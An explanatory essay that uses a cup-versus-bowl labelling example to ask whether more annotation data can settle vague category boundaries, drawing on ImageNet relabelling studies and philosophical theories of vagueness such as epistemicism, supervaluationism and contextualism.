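# Unclear categories and disagreeing labels: can more data settle where a category ends?

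## What is a label, and how can a category be unclear?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to classify things from examples that people have already classified. Programs that filter spam, read X-rays or flag hateful posts usually learn this way. The method needs categories, and many categories have no agreed boundary. People who know what a bowl is still disagree about whether some vessels are bowls. Whether more data could settle such disagreements depends on why people disagree and on what "more data" means. It might mean further examples, further opinions on the same example, better measurements, stricter definitions or new kinds of case.

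### Sorting cups from bowls

Suppose a shop has 10,000 photographs of vessels and wants a program that sorts them into "cup" and "bowl". Each photograph is an *item*. The program receives *features*, which are numbers that describe the item, such as the brightness of each pixel or the vessel's measured height and width. The shop hires *annotators*, people who choose a category for each photograph (a language model can also do this). The category an annotator chooses is the *label*. The set of available categories, "cup" and "bowl", is the *category scheme*, and the written instructions for applying it are the *guideline*.

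The shop sets aside 1,000 of the labelled photographs and trains a program, the *model*, on the other 9,000. For each photograph, the model computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "cup" and 0 for "bowl" become e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. A loss function then compares the probabilities with the label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, so the loss is about 0.13 if the annotator chose "cup" and 2.13 if the annotator chose "bowl". Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the total loss. Afterwards, the shop runs the model on the 1,000 photographs it set aside and takes the most probable category as the model's answer. The *test score* is the share of these answers that match the labels.

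In both training and testing, "cup" counts as the right answer because an annotator chose it, and nothing in the procedure checks that choice against the vessel itself. The procedure also allows only one right answer per photograph, so when annotators disagree, the people who build datasets commonly keep the *majority label*, the one that most annotators chose, and drop the rest. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of how language researchers deal with disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) call this reliance on one right answer the "single ground truth" assumption and describe growing opposition to it.

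The assumption often fails even in ImageNet-1k, the most famous image collection. It dates from 2012 and gives each photograph one of 1,000 categories, and vision researchers still routinely report scores on its 50,000 validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images needed several labels, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. Earlier relabelling projects had found that between 11% and 21.6% of images needed several labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to more exhaustive labelling, so it partly depends on how thoroughly the annotators searched each image.

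A photograph of many objects is fairly easy to handle, because annotators can give it more labels. A photograph of a single object is harder when two annotators label it differently.

### Why two annotators differ

If Ana labels a photograph "cup" and Ben labels it "bowl", the dataset holds the same two entries whatever their reasons were. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) compared three collections of emotion labels and found that similar amounts of measured disagreement can come from different processes. In one collection, made from sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, one of the three annotators named an emotion for only 184 of 1,677 passages, and someone counting carelessly would treat the blanks as disagreement.

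The reasons matter because a remedy for one does nothing for another. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reached this conclusion after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They cite a study of managers who treated every low-agreement label as a mistake and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the task was unclear. Five reasons cover most of what can happen between Ana and Ben: a slip, missing information, ambiguity, vagueness, and a difference of standards or values. (Harvey and colleagues divide the ground a little differently and have no separate entry for vagueness.)

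Ben may have pressed the wrong key. A slip like this produces a label that is wrong by the annotator's own standard, and Ben will correct it when he sees the photograph again. More labels for the same photograph, from Ben or others, help here because careful annotators rarely slip on the same item.

People can contradict their own earlier answers for the same reasons that two people disagree, and not only by mistake. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) asked 60 students to make the same 132 category judgements, such as whether chess is a sport, in two separate sessions. The students often contradicted themselves, and the researchers used a statistical model to trace several of the contradictions to students who used a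 different criterion the second time.

The photograph may also show too little. If it was taken from straight above, it shows the vessel's round rim but not its height, so Ana and Ben both have to guess. They would agree at once if they had the vessel in front of them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had an expert relabel the animals in ImageNet's "mink" class. For 30% of the validation photographs, the expert could not determine the species because the animal was blurry, far away or partly hidden. Short texts can also leave out necessary information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate language models on subjective tasks, gives the example of a post that contains a reclaimed slur, which readers can't judge to be hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it. In such cases, new information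 about the item itself helps, such as a second photograph, a measured height or the writer's identity. Asking a thousand more people to label the view from above would only measure how people guess. Collecting photographs of other vessels would make the guess more likely to be right, but this vessel's height would still be unknown.

An ambiguous word or item, by contrast, has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be clear. Suppose Ana and Ben label a photograph of a wide silver racing trophy. Ana takes "cup" to mean a prize and labels the trophy "cup". Ben takes "cup" to mean a drinking vessel, sees a broad open shape, and labels it "bowl". In text, *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the fragment "Berlin decided ...", where "Berlin" may count as a location or as an organisation, since the city's name can refer to a government. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one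 for the bird and one for the machine. In each case, one sentence in the guideline settles which reading to use, such as "a cup is a vessel for drinking". More photographs do not settle it unless they come with information about which reading the annotator had in mind.

Suppose Ana and Ben now take "bowl" in the same sense and are looking at the vessel, which is 8 centimetres high, 12 across and has no handle. They may still disagree, because "bowl" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases even in a single sense. The linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. As *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) summarises the experiment, people named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed widely over shapes in between, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. More annotators would give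 the shop a more exact record of the split, which is useful. But a 55 to 45 split shows how people use the two words, and it takes a further argument to conclude that the vessel is a cup.

Lastly, annotators may see the same thing and read the words the same way, but apply different standards or values. Suppose the shop adds a category "unsuitable for sale", and a photograph shows a mug with a crude joke on it. Ana and Ben both get the joke, but disagree about whether a decent shop would stock the mug. Sometimes the standard belongs to a community. Kisel and colleagues note that "weasel" in British English covers the least weasel and a few other small species, while Americans may apply it to the whole family, including minks and polecats. Xu and Jurgens report that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and that moral values influence judgements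 of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. For less charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits do not consistently explain the differences. A larger and better chosen group of annotators can show who holds which standard, but the shop still has to decide whose standard it wants.

These reasons mix in practice. The line between vagueness and a difference of standards is not sharp, since a person who asks more of a bowl than others do is applying a kind of personal standard. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct either, because annotators can all misread the concept in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues stress. Kisel and colleagues report that every photograph in ImageNet's "canoe" validation class shows a kayak. The annotators who built the collection saw one proposed category per image and had only to confirm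 it, with no alternatives to choose from.

### Telling ambiguity from vagueness

Most words are both ambiguous and vague, so the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates them by what a speaker is free to do. "Child" can mean a person's offspring of any age or a person who has not grown up. A speaker can resolve this ambiguity by saying which they mean, without departing from ordinary English. But they cannot resolve the word's vagueness by intending "child" to literally mean "anyone under eighteen", because the word has no such sense. Listeners would take that as a special usage for a special purpose.

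Vagueness also differs from *generality*, which is only a matter of how much a term covers. "Child" covers both girls and boys, but that by itself creates no borderline cases. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word also has many possible precise readings. The readings of "tall" are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the readings of "bat" are an animal and a piece of sports equipment. Whether vagueness counts as ambiguity seems to be a question about the word "ambiguity" more than about the facts. For labelling, the narrower use, which excludes vagueness, is more useful. A guideline can specify the animal rather than the sports equipment and still follow ordinary English, but ordinary English gives no reason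 to choose 185 cm over 186 cm.

The pattern of people's answers can show whether they use different cut-offs or judge by different features. Suppose five vessels are lined up from narrowest to widest, and each person's answers are written as a row of digits, with 1 for a bowl and 0 for anything else. If Ana and Ben both go by width but put the cut-off in different places, their answers might be 00111 and 00011, and everything that Ben calls a bowl is also a bowl for Ana. If Carla goes by the lack of a handle, her answers might be 01001, which no cut-off for width could produce.

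Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, applied this logic to 250 psychology students, who had judged 24 candidate items for each of eight categories. Their model groups people who share an ordering of the items, and allows members of a group to differ in how far along the ordering an item must be before they accept it. A student who thinks of sport as exertion will rank hiking above darts, while one who thinks of rules and competition will do the reverse. They treat differences between groups as ambiguity and differences within a group as vagueness, and found both even among first-year students at one university. Their "ambiguity" is broader than a dictionary's, since all these students presumably had the same dictionary sense of "sports" in mind. A guideline that names the intended criterion would remove the differences between groups but not the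 differences in cut-off.

### What no classifier can repair

Pattern recognition researchers arrived at a related division by studying what makes classification difficult for a model. Ho and Basu (2002), in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, looked for ways to measure this difficulty, focusing on the shape of the boundary between classes. Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, lists *class ambiguity* among the sources of difficulty, meaning that for some items no algorithm can tell the classes apart with the features given.

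Ho gives two causes. The classes may be poorly defined and therefore inseparable, like the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1", which have the same shape in many fonts. Or the classes may be well defined, but the features too weak to distinguish them. A program can sort shells by their shape, but it can't tell from shape what time of day someone collected a shell, or with which hand. A better classifier can't fix either problem. If two items have identical features, any fixed rule gives both the same answer, so when their labels differ, the rule gets at least one of them wrong. The lowest error rate any program can reach with those features is called the *Bayes error*.

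Ho's first example, the letter "l" and the numeral "1", is slightly odd because both characters are well defined. Whoever typed the character typed one or the other, and the characters around it usually show which, as Ho accepts in saying that the solution lies in the context. The example is therefore a case of missing information, like the photograph from above. The in-between vessel illustrates a poorly defined concept better, because Ana and Ben could know its exact height and weight, see it from every side, and still be no closer to agreeing. So "no classifier can fix this" covers some problems that better data would fix and some that it might not. Ho also separates class ambiguity from the difficulty of sparse samples, which more labelled examples can remedy. In that case, a model has seen too few examples and its decisions on new items are largely arbitrary.

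### Relative and absolute borderline cases

The main question is whether better data would settle a doubtful case, and philosophers have a pair of terms for the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces them with a boy who may or may not be obese. Nobody can tell by looking at him, so his mother calculates his body mass index, which is his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres. In the example, a value above 30 counts as obese, so a boy 1.50 metres tall is obese if he weighs more than 67.5 kilograms. The calculation leaves some cases in doubt, and the mother can then check a weight-for-height chart. The chart is not decisive either, because it ignores the ratio of fat to muscle and the size of the boy's bones.

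The boy is a *relative borderline case* if current methods cannot settle whether he is obese but a better method could. He is an *absolute borderline case* only if no possible method could settle it, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from the concept of obesity rather than from the measurements. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce expressed this idea in a 1902 dictionary entry, where he wrote that a proposition is vague when its application to some possible case is uncertain "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", and not because the interpreter is ignorant.

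New evidence can settle some doubtful cases, which are called relative borderline cases. For example, murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. In contrast, if someone cuts off one of a two-headed man's heads, no autopsy can settle whether he has been decapitated. One can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but that replaces the original concept with a new one of the same name.

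Nobody can observe that a borderline case is absolute. People can observe only that every method they have tried has failed, which is equally true of a relative borderline case for which nobody has yet invented the right test. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, although the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from examples like this that one should never give up on a question by declaring it indeterminate. Few people accept that conclusion, which would require a shop to keep measuring its vessels indefinitely.

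For Ana and Ben, the photograph from above is a relative borderline case and a side view closes it. The vessel that still divides them when they have it in their hands, know its dimensions and agree on what "bowl" means is a candidate for an absolute one. It is only a candidate, because a fact about its manufacture or its use might yet persuade them both. (Whether an absolute borderline case has a correct answer that nobody can know, or no correct answer at all, is a matter on which theories of vagueness divide.)

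### Two senses of "ontology"

The word "ontology" causes confusion here because philosophers and computer scientists use it differently. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists and what kinds of things there are. In computing, an ontology is a category scheme, usually an elaborate one, that lists categories and the relations between them. The question "Is there a line between cups and bowls in the ontology?" can therefore be about the vessels themselves or about the category scheme. "Category scheme" is the safer term for the computing sense.

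ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", although people now use the terms interchangeably. When Kisel and colleagues ran a model that matches images to category names, it put 35.8% of the photographs labeled "laptop" under "laptop" and 44.6% under "notebook". More photographs seem unlikely to solve this problem. The obvious fix is to merge the classes, which changes the category scheme rather than any fact about the computers.

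Reorganising a labelling scheme can also affect how well people agree. Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi (2023), in *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement*, trace some disagreements to annotators focusing on different features of the same object, so that one labels a car "sports car" and another "convertible". They built a hierarchy in which visible properties separate each category from its neighbours. Two annotators who used it on 191 photographs of musical instruments agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The test was small, and the paper reports no score for the same two people working without the hierarchy. Even a perfect score would not settle the philosophical question of where a category ends, since two people can apply an arbitrary division consistently.

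The philosophical question is whether vessels fall into two kinds regardless of what anyone writes in a scheme. Some philosophers hold that the world itself can be vague, not only our words for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this view *ontic vagueness* and notes that it has had less influence in cognitive science than accounts that place vagueness in the meanings of words or in the limits of what people can tell apart.

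## Is there a correct boundary for labels to reveal?

Suppose the shop gives 100 careful annotators the vessel that Ana and Ben disagree about, which is 8 centimetres high and 12 across. The annotators can pick it up and measure it. Sixty label it "bowl" and 40 label it "cup". The shop could pay for a million more labels, but it isn't obvious that they would show what the vessel is.

### An argument in four steps

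There is a short argument that they would not:

1. A learner can at best recover how people assign labels.
2. In some cases, people's practice of using a word does not settle which label is right.
3. Further labels are more of the same practice.
4. So further labels show where the open cases lie, without closing them.

Philosophers of vagueness write about words and truth, and rarely about datasets. The implications given here for the 60 to 40 split are therefore inferences from their theories, except where a work on machine learning makes the connection.

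Labels can reveal a lot about how people label things. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, imagine a man called Max who sorts the numbers between 0 and 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1". Max always gives the same answer to the same number, and if he accepts one number he accepts every larger one. His answers must therefore switch somewhere, and anyone can find the place by repeated halving. If Max rejects 0.5, the next question is about 0.75, and so on. Ten questions locate the switch to within a thousandth. Another character, Zora, has only a probability of answering "close to 1" for each number, and enough questions would reveal those probabilities too. But if Max switches at 0.83, that is a fact about Max. It doesn't follow that numbers above 0.83 really are close to 1, and Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov deliberately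 leave that question aside. A model trained on Max's labels can learn where he switches, but not whether that is the correct boundary.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives a psychologist's explanation of why people's practice would leave some cases open. People learn most words by hearing others apply them to typical things. They seldom hear anyone name an in-between object, so usage there can stay undefined. When asked about such an object, people partly estimate what others would call it, but the others are estimating too. If Ana says "bowl" because she expects most people to say "bowl", and everyone else reasons the same way, there may be no firmer opinion for her to estimate correctly.

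The claim that further labels are more of the same practice seems safe if the new annotators are like the old ones and look at the same vessel in the same way. The millionth annotator learned the word "bowl" much as the first hundred did, though an expert with a new instrument would add something else. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on the second premise, on which theories of vagueness differ.

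### The sorites paradox

Those theories are largely attempts to solve one puzzle, the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. Nobody wants to say that a single grain makes the difference, so the reasoning continues to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

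The same puzzle arises for the shop with vessels 8 centimetres high. One that is 20 centimetres across is a bowl, and making a bowl a tenth of a millimetre narrower surely leaves it a bowl. By this reasoning, after 1,500 such steps, a vessel 5 centimetres across is also a bowl, though anyone would call it a cup or a tumbler.

The starting point is true and the conclusion is false, so in ordinary logic one of the steps must fail. That means some bowl stops being a bowl when it becomes a tenth of a millimetre narrower. This is hard to believe, although nobody is troubled that a trained model's top category has to change from "bowl" to "cup" at some width. The paradox is about what the vessels are, and the model's switching point, like Max's, doesn't settle that.

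### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, most famously the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where those boundaries are. On this view, the vessel either is or isn't a bowl, and at least one of the two groups of annotators is wrong.

The view keeps ordinary logic intact, and there is a decent argument that people already accept something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the argument with bets. Suppose Ana bets, at each of the 1,500 steps, that bowls do not end there. If bowls do end somewhere, she loses one of the bets, so she ought to give each step some small probability of being the boundary. The philosopher Hartry Field has a good reply. He argues that no rational man can fear that he has just this moment passed the threshold into being old, although the fear would at least make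 sense if there were a threshold.

Williamson holds that usage fixes such a line. On his view, meaning *supervenes* on use, so two communities could not differ in what they mean by "bowl" without differing somewhere in how they are disposed to use it. Nature may help fix the line for a word like "gold", but probably not for "thin" or "bowl". An epistemicist can therefore reject the second premise as it stands, because people's practice does settle which label is right. But practice might settle this without enabling anyone to find out which label it is. The argument needs only the weaker claim that practice leaves people unable to tell, and Williamson accepts that claim.

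Even if usage fixes the line, a million labels recording that usage need not reveal it, because nobody knows the rule that leads from usage to the line. Epistemicists do not claim that the line falls where half of all speakers switch. Williamson suggests that when usage is evenly balanced, the word fails to apply, since a statement is false if nothing makes it true. (If this holds for both words, an exact 50-50 split would make the vessel neither a bowl nor a cup.) To check any proposed rule, we would already need to know the correct boundaries. Williamson compares the line's position to the weather in the distant future. Labels also capture only a small part of usage, which includes everything speakers are disposed to say.

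Williamson also explains why people who are right about a borderline case still don't know that they are. Suppose a vessel of this height is a bowl only if it is at least 11.83 centimetres wide. Ana calls a vessel 11.84 centimetres wide a bowl, and she is right. But she can't see a difference of a fifth of a millimetre, so she would also have called a vessel 11.82 centimetres wide a bowl, and been wrong. She was right by luck, so she didn't know the first vessel was a bowl. Williamson concludes that people can know that a vague word applies to something only if it also applies to things that differ slightly from it, a requirement he calls a *margin for error*.

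Ana's luck would not matter if averaging many people's guesses could find the line that no individual knows. Averaging a million guesses finds a true value if the guesses scatter evenly around it, but there is no way to check whether they do so around the hidden line. If annotators switch at 11.2 centimetres on average and the line is at 11.83, a million labels would give a very precise estimate of 11.2. So even if epistemicism is true, it provides no reason to expect the labels to find the line, although the majority could still happen to be right.

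Williamson's explanation of our ignorance relies on a condition on knowledge that concerns how easily a person's words might have meant something else. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns argue that knowledge does not require this condition, and that even if it did, the boundaries would not be unknowable as a result. If they are right, epistemicists need another explanation, but the shop still has no method for finding the boundary.

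Hampton objects to the idea that a category has an exact but hidden boundary. If Scots and New Zealanders apply "tall" differently, then either one nation is systematically wrong about its own word or each has its own exact boundary. If each has its own, the same question arises for each region and eventually for each person. This seems a serious problem for epistemicism, though an epistemicist could accept that there are many dialects, each with its own boundary.

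### Many lines, none of them privileged

Most philosophers who reject the hidden line think that the meaning of "bowl" leaves some cases unsettled. The most influential version of this view is *supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine gave its classic form in 1975. A *precisification* is a way of making a vague word exact without changing its clear cases. For vessels 8 centimetres high, "at least 11 centimetres across" and "at least 13 centimetres across" might both be admissible precisifications of "bowl", but "at least 2 centimetres across" is not. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

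The vessel 20 centimetres across is a bowl on every precisification. The one 12 centimetres across is a bowl if the line is at 11 but not if it is at 13, so "this is a bowl" is neither true nor false. "This is a bowl or it is not" is still true, because it holds wherever one puts the line. Supervaluationists treat the paradox similarly. It is true that bowls end at some width, since they do on every precisification, but it is not true of any particular width that they end there. Critics find this last result suspicious because a claim that something exists usually needs an example.

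On this view, the 60 to 40 split leaves open whether the vessel is a bowl, and neither group is wrong if both draw the line in an admissible place. A 95 to 5 split would leave the question just as open, provided that the five understand the word. More labels would help the shop map the range of widths over which competent speakers differ, as the fourth step of the argument predicts. But counting the five dissenters can't show whether they have an admissible line or have misunderstood "bowl".

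### Degrees of being a bowl

Degree theorists let truth vary from 0 to 1. "This is a bowl" might be true to degree 1 for the widest vessel, 0.6 for the one in dispute and 0 for the tumbler. Each step of the sorites paradox is then nearly true, but the small errors in its 1,500 steps add up to a large one.

If the 60 to 40 split measured this degree, degree theory would be the most encouraging of these theories for someone collecting data. A million labels would give the share who say "bowl" to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so we would know almost exactly to what degree the vessel is a bowl.

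But the share of annotators who apply a label does not behave as a degree of truth should. In the usual version of the theory, "A or B" is as true as the truer of its two parts. Hampton reports an experiment in which 60% of participants counted mushrooms as vegetables and nobody counted them as fruit. "Fruit or vegetable" should then have reached 60%, but every participant accepted it, probably because people merge the two categories into something like "greengrocery". Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also warn against treating probabilities of a response as degrees of truth. "Zora has a 0.6 probability of saying yes" is either true or false and combines with other statements by ordinary logic, whereas partly true statements need special rules.

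Hampton nonetheless thinks the share of "yes" answers is a reasonable measure of graded membership, because it reflects how comfortable speakers feel about using the word. This seems right as psychology, but it would not tell the shop which of two shelves to put the vessel on, since a share of 0.6 doesn't make "bowl" the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. Degree theorists would say that a yes-or-no label is the wrong kind for the shop to ask for.

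They have their own problem with precision, because they replace a sharp line between bowls and other vessels with a sharp line between vessels that are bowls to degree 0.600 and vessels that are bowls to degree 0.601. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

### A line that moves

Contextualists think that the boundary shifts with the situation, often while a person is looking for it. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted a pattern in how people name colours and tested it with two psychologists. As people move through a series of shades from blue to green, they switch to "green" at some point. If they then go back, they keep saying "green" for some shades they called "blue" a moment earlier. The switch changes how they see the neighbouring shades, so they never find two adjacent shades with a boundary between them.

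If vessels work like colours, an annotator who goes from wide vessels to narrow ones may call the disputed vessel a bowl, then call it a cup on the way back. The 60 to 40 split might then partly reflect the order in which people saw the photographs. Where the boundary falls also depends on the purpose of the distinction. Delia Graff Fara, another philosopher in this group, gives the example of choosing a cherry tree for a garden. Distinguishing two trees of almost the same height isn't worth the effort, so for that purpose both are tall or neither is.

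More labels can help here if they come with a record of the context. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) point out in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* that contextualism is mostly compatible with supervised learning if the model receives the information that the word's interpretation depends on, such as what the speaker has already said. Without this information, even a million labels would only average over unknown contexts.

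Raffman later argued that some disagreement would survive even if everyone had the same context. Her example is ballerinas in 2024, where a competent speaker running down a list of ages can stop applying "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. All of these stopping places are permissible, and a speaker who picks one has no grounds for correcting a speaker who picks another. Stewart Shapiro goes further, holding that a speaker's judgement in a borderline case can make the description true for the conversation as long as the listeners do not resist. On his view Ana and Ben may both be right, and each label settles the question only in the setting where the annotator gave it.

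### Why a "borderline" label moves the problem

This may suggest that the shop is wrong to force a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses judges, who cannot answer "I don't know" and so have to assert more than their evidence supports. It is not surprising if irrelevant things, such as lunch, then affect their verdicts. Annotators are often in the same position.

The difficulty also doesn't show that they have missed something about the vessel. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a creature with only two signals, a hoot and a yelp, for telling a companion about a fruit tree. The choice is hard when both signals are about equally likely to mislead the companion. The creature may already know all about the tree, but knowing how the companion will take each signal would make the choice easier. Ana may likewise know everything relevant about the vessel and still not know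 which label will mislead the shop less.

Adding a third label, "borderline", would separate annotators who are sure from those who choose only because they have to answer, but it would also replace one unclear boundary with two. Annotators will agree that the vessel 12 centimetres across is borderline and then split over one that is 13.5 across, with some calling it a bowl and others calling it borderline. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. A fourth label for cases between "bowl" and "borderline" would create further unclear boundaries, and so on.

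Higher-order vagueness is awkward for theorists who want a buffer zone between true and false, including many supervaluationists. Epistemicists are more comfortable with it. In *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, Williamson (1997) notes that his explanation of ignorance predicts it. If people can't locate the last bowl because their knowledge needs a margin for error, they can't locate the last clear bowl for the same reason.

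Some philosophers think the regress is an illusion, and Raffman points out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of the regress reply that people rarely say "a million million" either, but the phrase still has a meaning. For labelling, borderline borderline cases are enough to cause trouble, whether or not there are higher levels.

Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, tested whether people answer more consistently from one occasion to the next when they can put uncertain items into a "don't know" category. The option improved consistency for factual questions but not for questions about concepts. Apparently people have a stable sense of which facts they are unsure of, but not of which conceptual cases are doubtful. This is only indirect evidence about adding a third label, because "don't know" is not quite the same answer as "borderline".

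Recording the shares of people's answers avoids the regress, but only because it describes how people respond. The regress returns when someone asks which response is correct. Suppose Zora's probability of saying "close to 1" is 0.4 on half of all occasions and 0.8 on the other half. Her overall probability is then 0.6. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use a general version of this result to argue that describing responses doesn't require probabilities of probabilities.

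### People, models and cloudy skies

A slider from "no" to "yes" offers many more options than three labels. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used one to compare people with a model. They took questions containing the words "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" or "young" from two existing collections of questions about photographs, and asked ten people to answer each question on a scale from 0 to 100. When they arranged the photographs by average rating, the ratings formed a smooth S-shaped curve, with clear cases at the two ends and a gradual rise between them.

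The model, a 2019 system called LXMERT, had learned from single-answer labels. Its outputs were near 0 or 1 almost everywhere, even for skies that people placed in the middle. It could also have answered "partly cloudy" or "overcast", but it gave more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no". In one of the collections, nearly half of the selected photographs had at least one dissenting answer from the original annotators. The model's accuracy on undisputed photographs was lowest for "sunny", at 99.67%, and fell to 69.78% on disputed ones. Some of this drop is inevitable, because no single answer can match annotators who disagree. The extreme outputs are more informative, because the model could have given intermediate probabilities. The model is weak by current standards, so the result is better evidence about training on single labels than about what models can do.

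In a similar test with text, the researchers paired common nouns with right and wrong definitions and asked people how true the resulting statements were. People rated a few between true and false, such as "a baby is a person's brother or sister", but classifiers built on three language models again gave extreme answers.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also noticed that people's ratings of the in-between photographs were fairly close together, and suggested that annotators can agree about borderline cases if they have a suitable way to express themselves. That would help with mapping the open cases, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured closeness by the standard error of the average, which for ten people is about a third of the spread between individuals. They had also removed annotators who were on the majority's side of the midpoint less than 75% of the time, so some of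 the agreement comes from the selection.

### Theories of vagueness as voting rules

Supervaluationism sounds a little like a vote that requires unanimity, and List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) make the comparison exact in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*. They treat each precisification as a perspective from which every sentence is either true or false, and each theory of vagueness as a rule for combining these perspectives into an overall verdict. The mathematics comes from the study of how courts and expert panels can combine their members' judgements.

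They do not discuss annotators, but their framework leaves open where the perspectives come from, so we can treat each annotator as a perspective. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge a greenish-blue vessel with a borderline shape.

| | "It is blue" | "It is a bowl" | "It is a blue bowl" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | true | true | true |
| Ben | true | false | false |
| Carla | false | true | false |
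| Majority | true | true | false |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | both |
| Ana's verdict alone | true | true | true |

Each annotator is consistent, yet the majority thinks that the vessel is blue, that it is a bowl and that it is not a blue bowl. A shop that takes the majority label for each question separately can end up with a contradictory catalogue. (*Subvaluationism* is the mirror image of supervaluationism. It counts a sentence as true if at least one perspective makes it true, so disputed sentences are both true and false.)

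List and colleagues then prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions. The rule should work for any combination of consistent perspectives. Whatever follows logically from true sentences should also be true. If all the perspectives agree about everything, their shared verdict should stand. The verdict on a sentence should depend only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence. Every perspective should be able to affect the verdict in some situation.

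If every sentence must also be either true or false and never both, no rule works. Dropping the requirement that every perspective matter makes rules possible again, but only "dictatorships", in which one perspective always decides. List and colleagues see this result as a form of epistemicism, in which one precisification is the right one, though the theorem does not determine which. The equivalent for a dataset would be to trust one annotator on everything, with no indication of which one.

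Majority voting does better when the disagreement concerns a single vague word and people differ only in where they draw the line. If Ana's line for "bowl" is at 11 centimetres, Carla's at 12 and Ben's at 13, the majority verdict on any vessel of this height matches Carla's, and her verdicts are consistent. But List and colleagues stress that this condition is demanding. The students who ordered the same sports differently, some by exertion and some by rules and competition, would not necessarily meet it. When several questions are connected, requiring a larger majority can prevent contradictions. In the blue bowl example, requiring more than two thirds is enough, but it leaves some questions without a verdict.

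The analogy fails because the theory assumes that every precisification is admissible, whereas annotators sometimes press the wrong key. If each of them slips on 1% of clear bowls, the chance that 100 annotators all label a clear bowl correctly is about 37%, and for 1,000 annotators it is almost zero. A shop that demanded unanimity would find more and more "open" cases as it bought more labels for each bowl. It would need some way to separate slips from defensible differences before applying the rule. Even where majority voting is consistent, that doesn't make Carla's line correct, because her line only happened to be in the middle.

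### Three objections

Scheffler's warning against giving up on a question too soon applies to the argument's second premise. Besides the snake's tail, another example is heat. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no answer. Such cases are a fair reason to be modest about any particular case, including the disputed vessel. But anatomy located the snake's tail, and polling more people about snakes would not have done so. Scheffler's examples are reasons to look for new kinds of evidence, and they are consistent with the claim that more labels of the same kind will not help.

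Raffman's experiments raise a different doubt. She found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If these speakers are competent, perhaps nobody is ever obliged to treat a case as borderline. Similarly, Fine argued in 2020 that a person going through a sorites series must suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular case. However, a pupil who thinks that "noonish" means "within ten minutes of noon" seems not to have learned the word.

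If Raffman and Fine are right, we should say that practice does not support any one way of labelling the whole series, rather than that it leaves *this* vessel open. The conclusion about labels hardly changes. A model could learn the line of a sharp-line speaker, a real-life Max, from that speaker's labels, but other competent speakers would still draw theirs elsewhere. On Raffman's own account, Max's stopping place has no authority over them.

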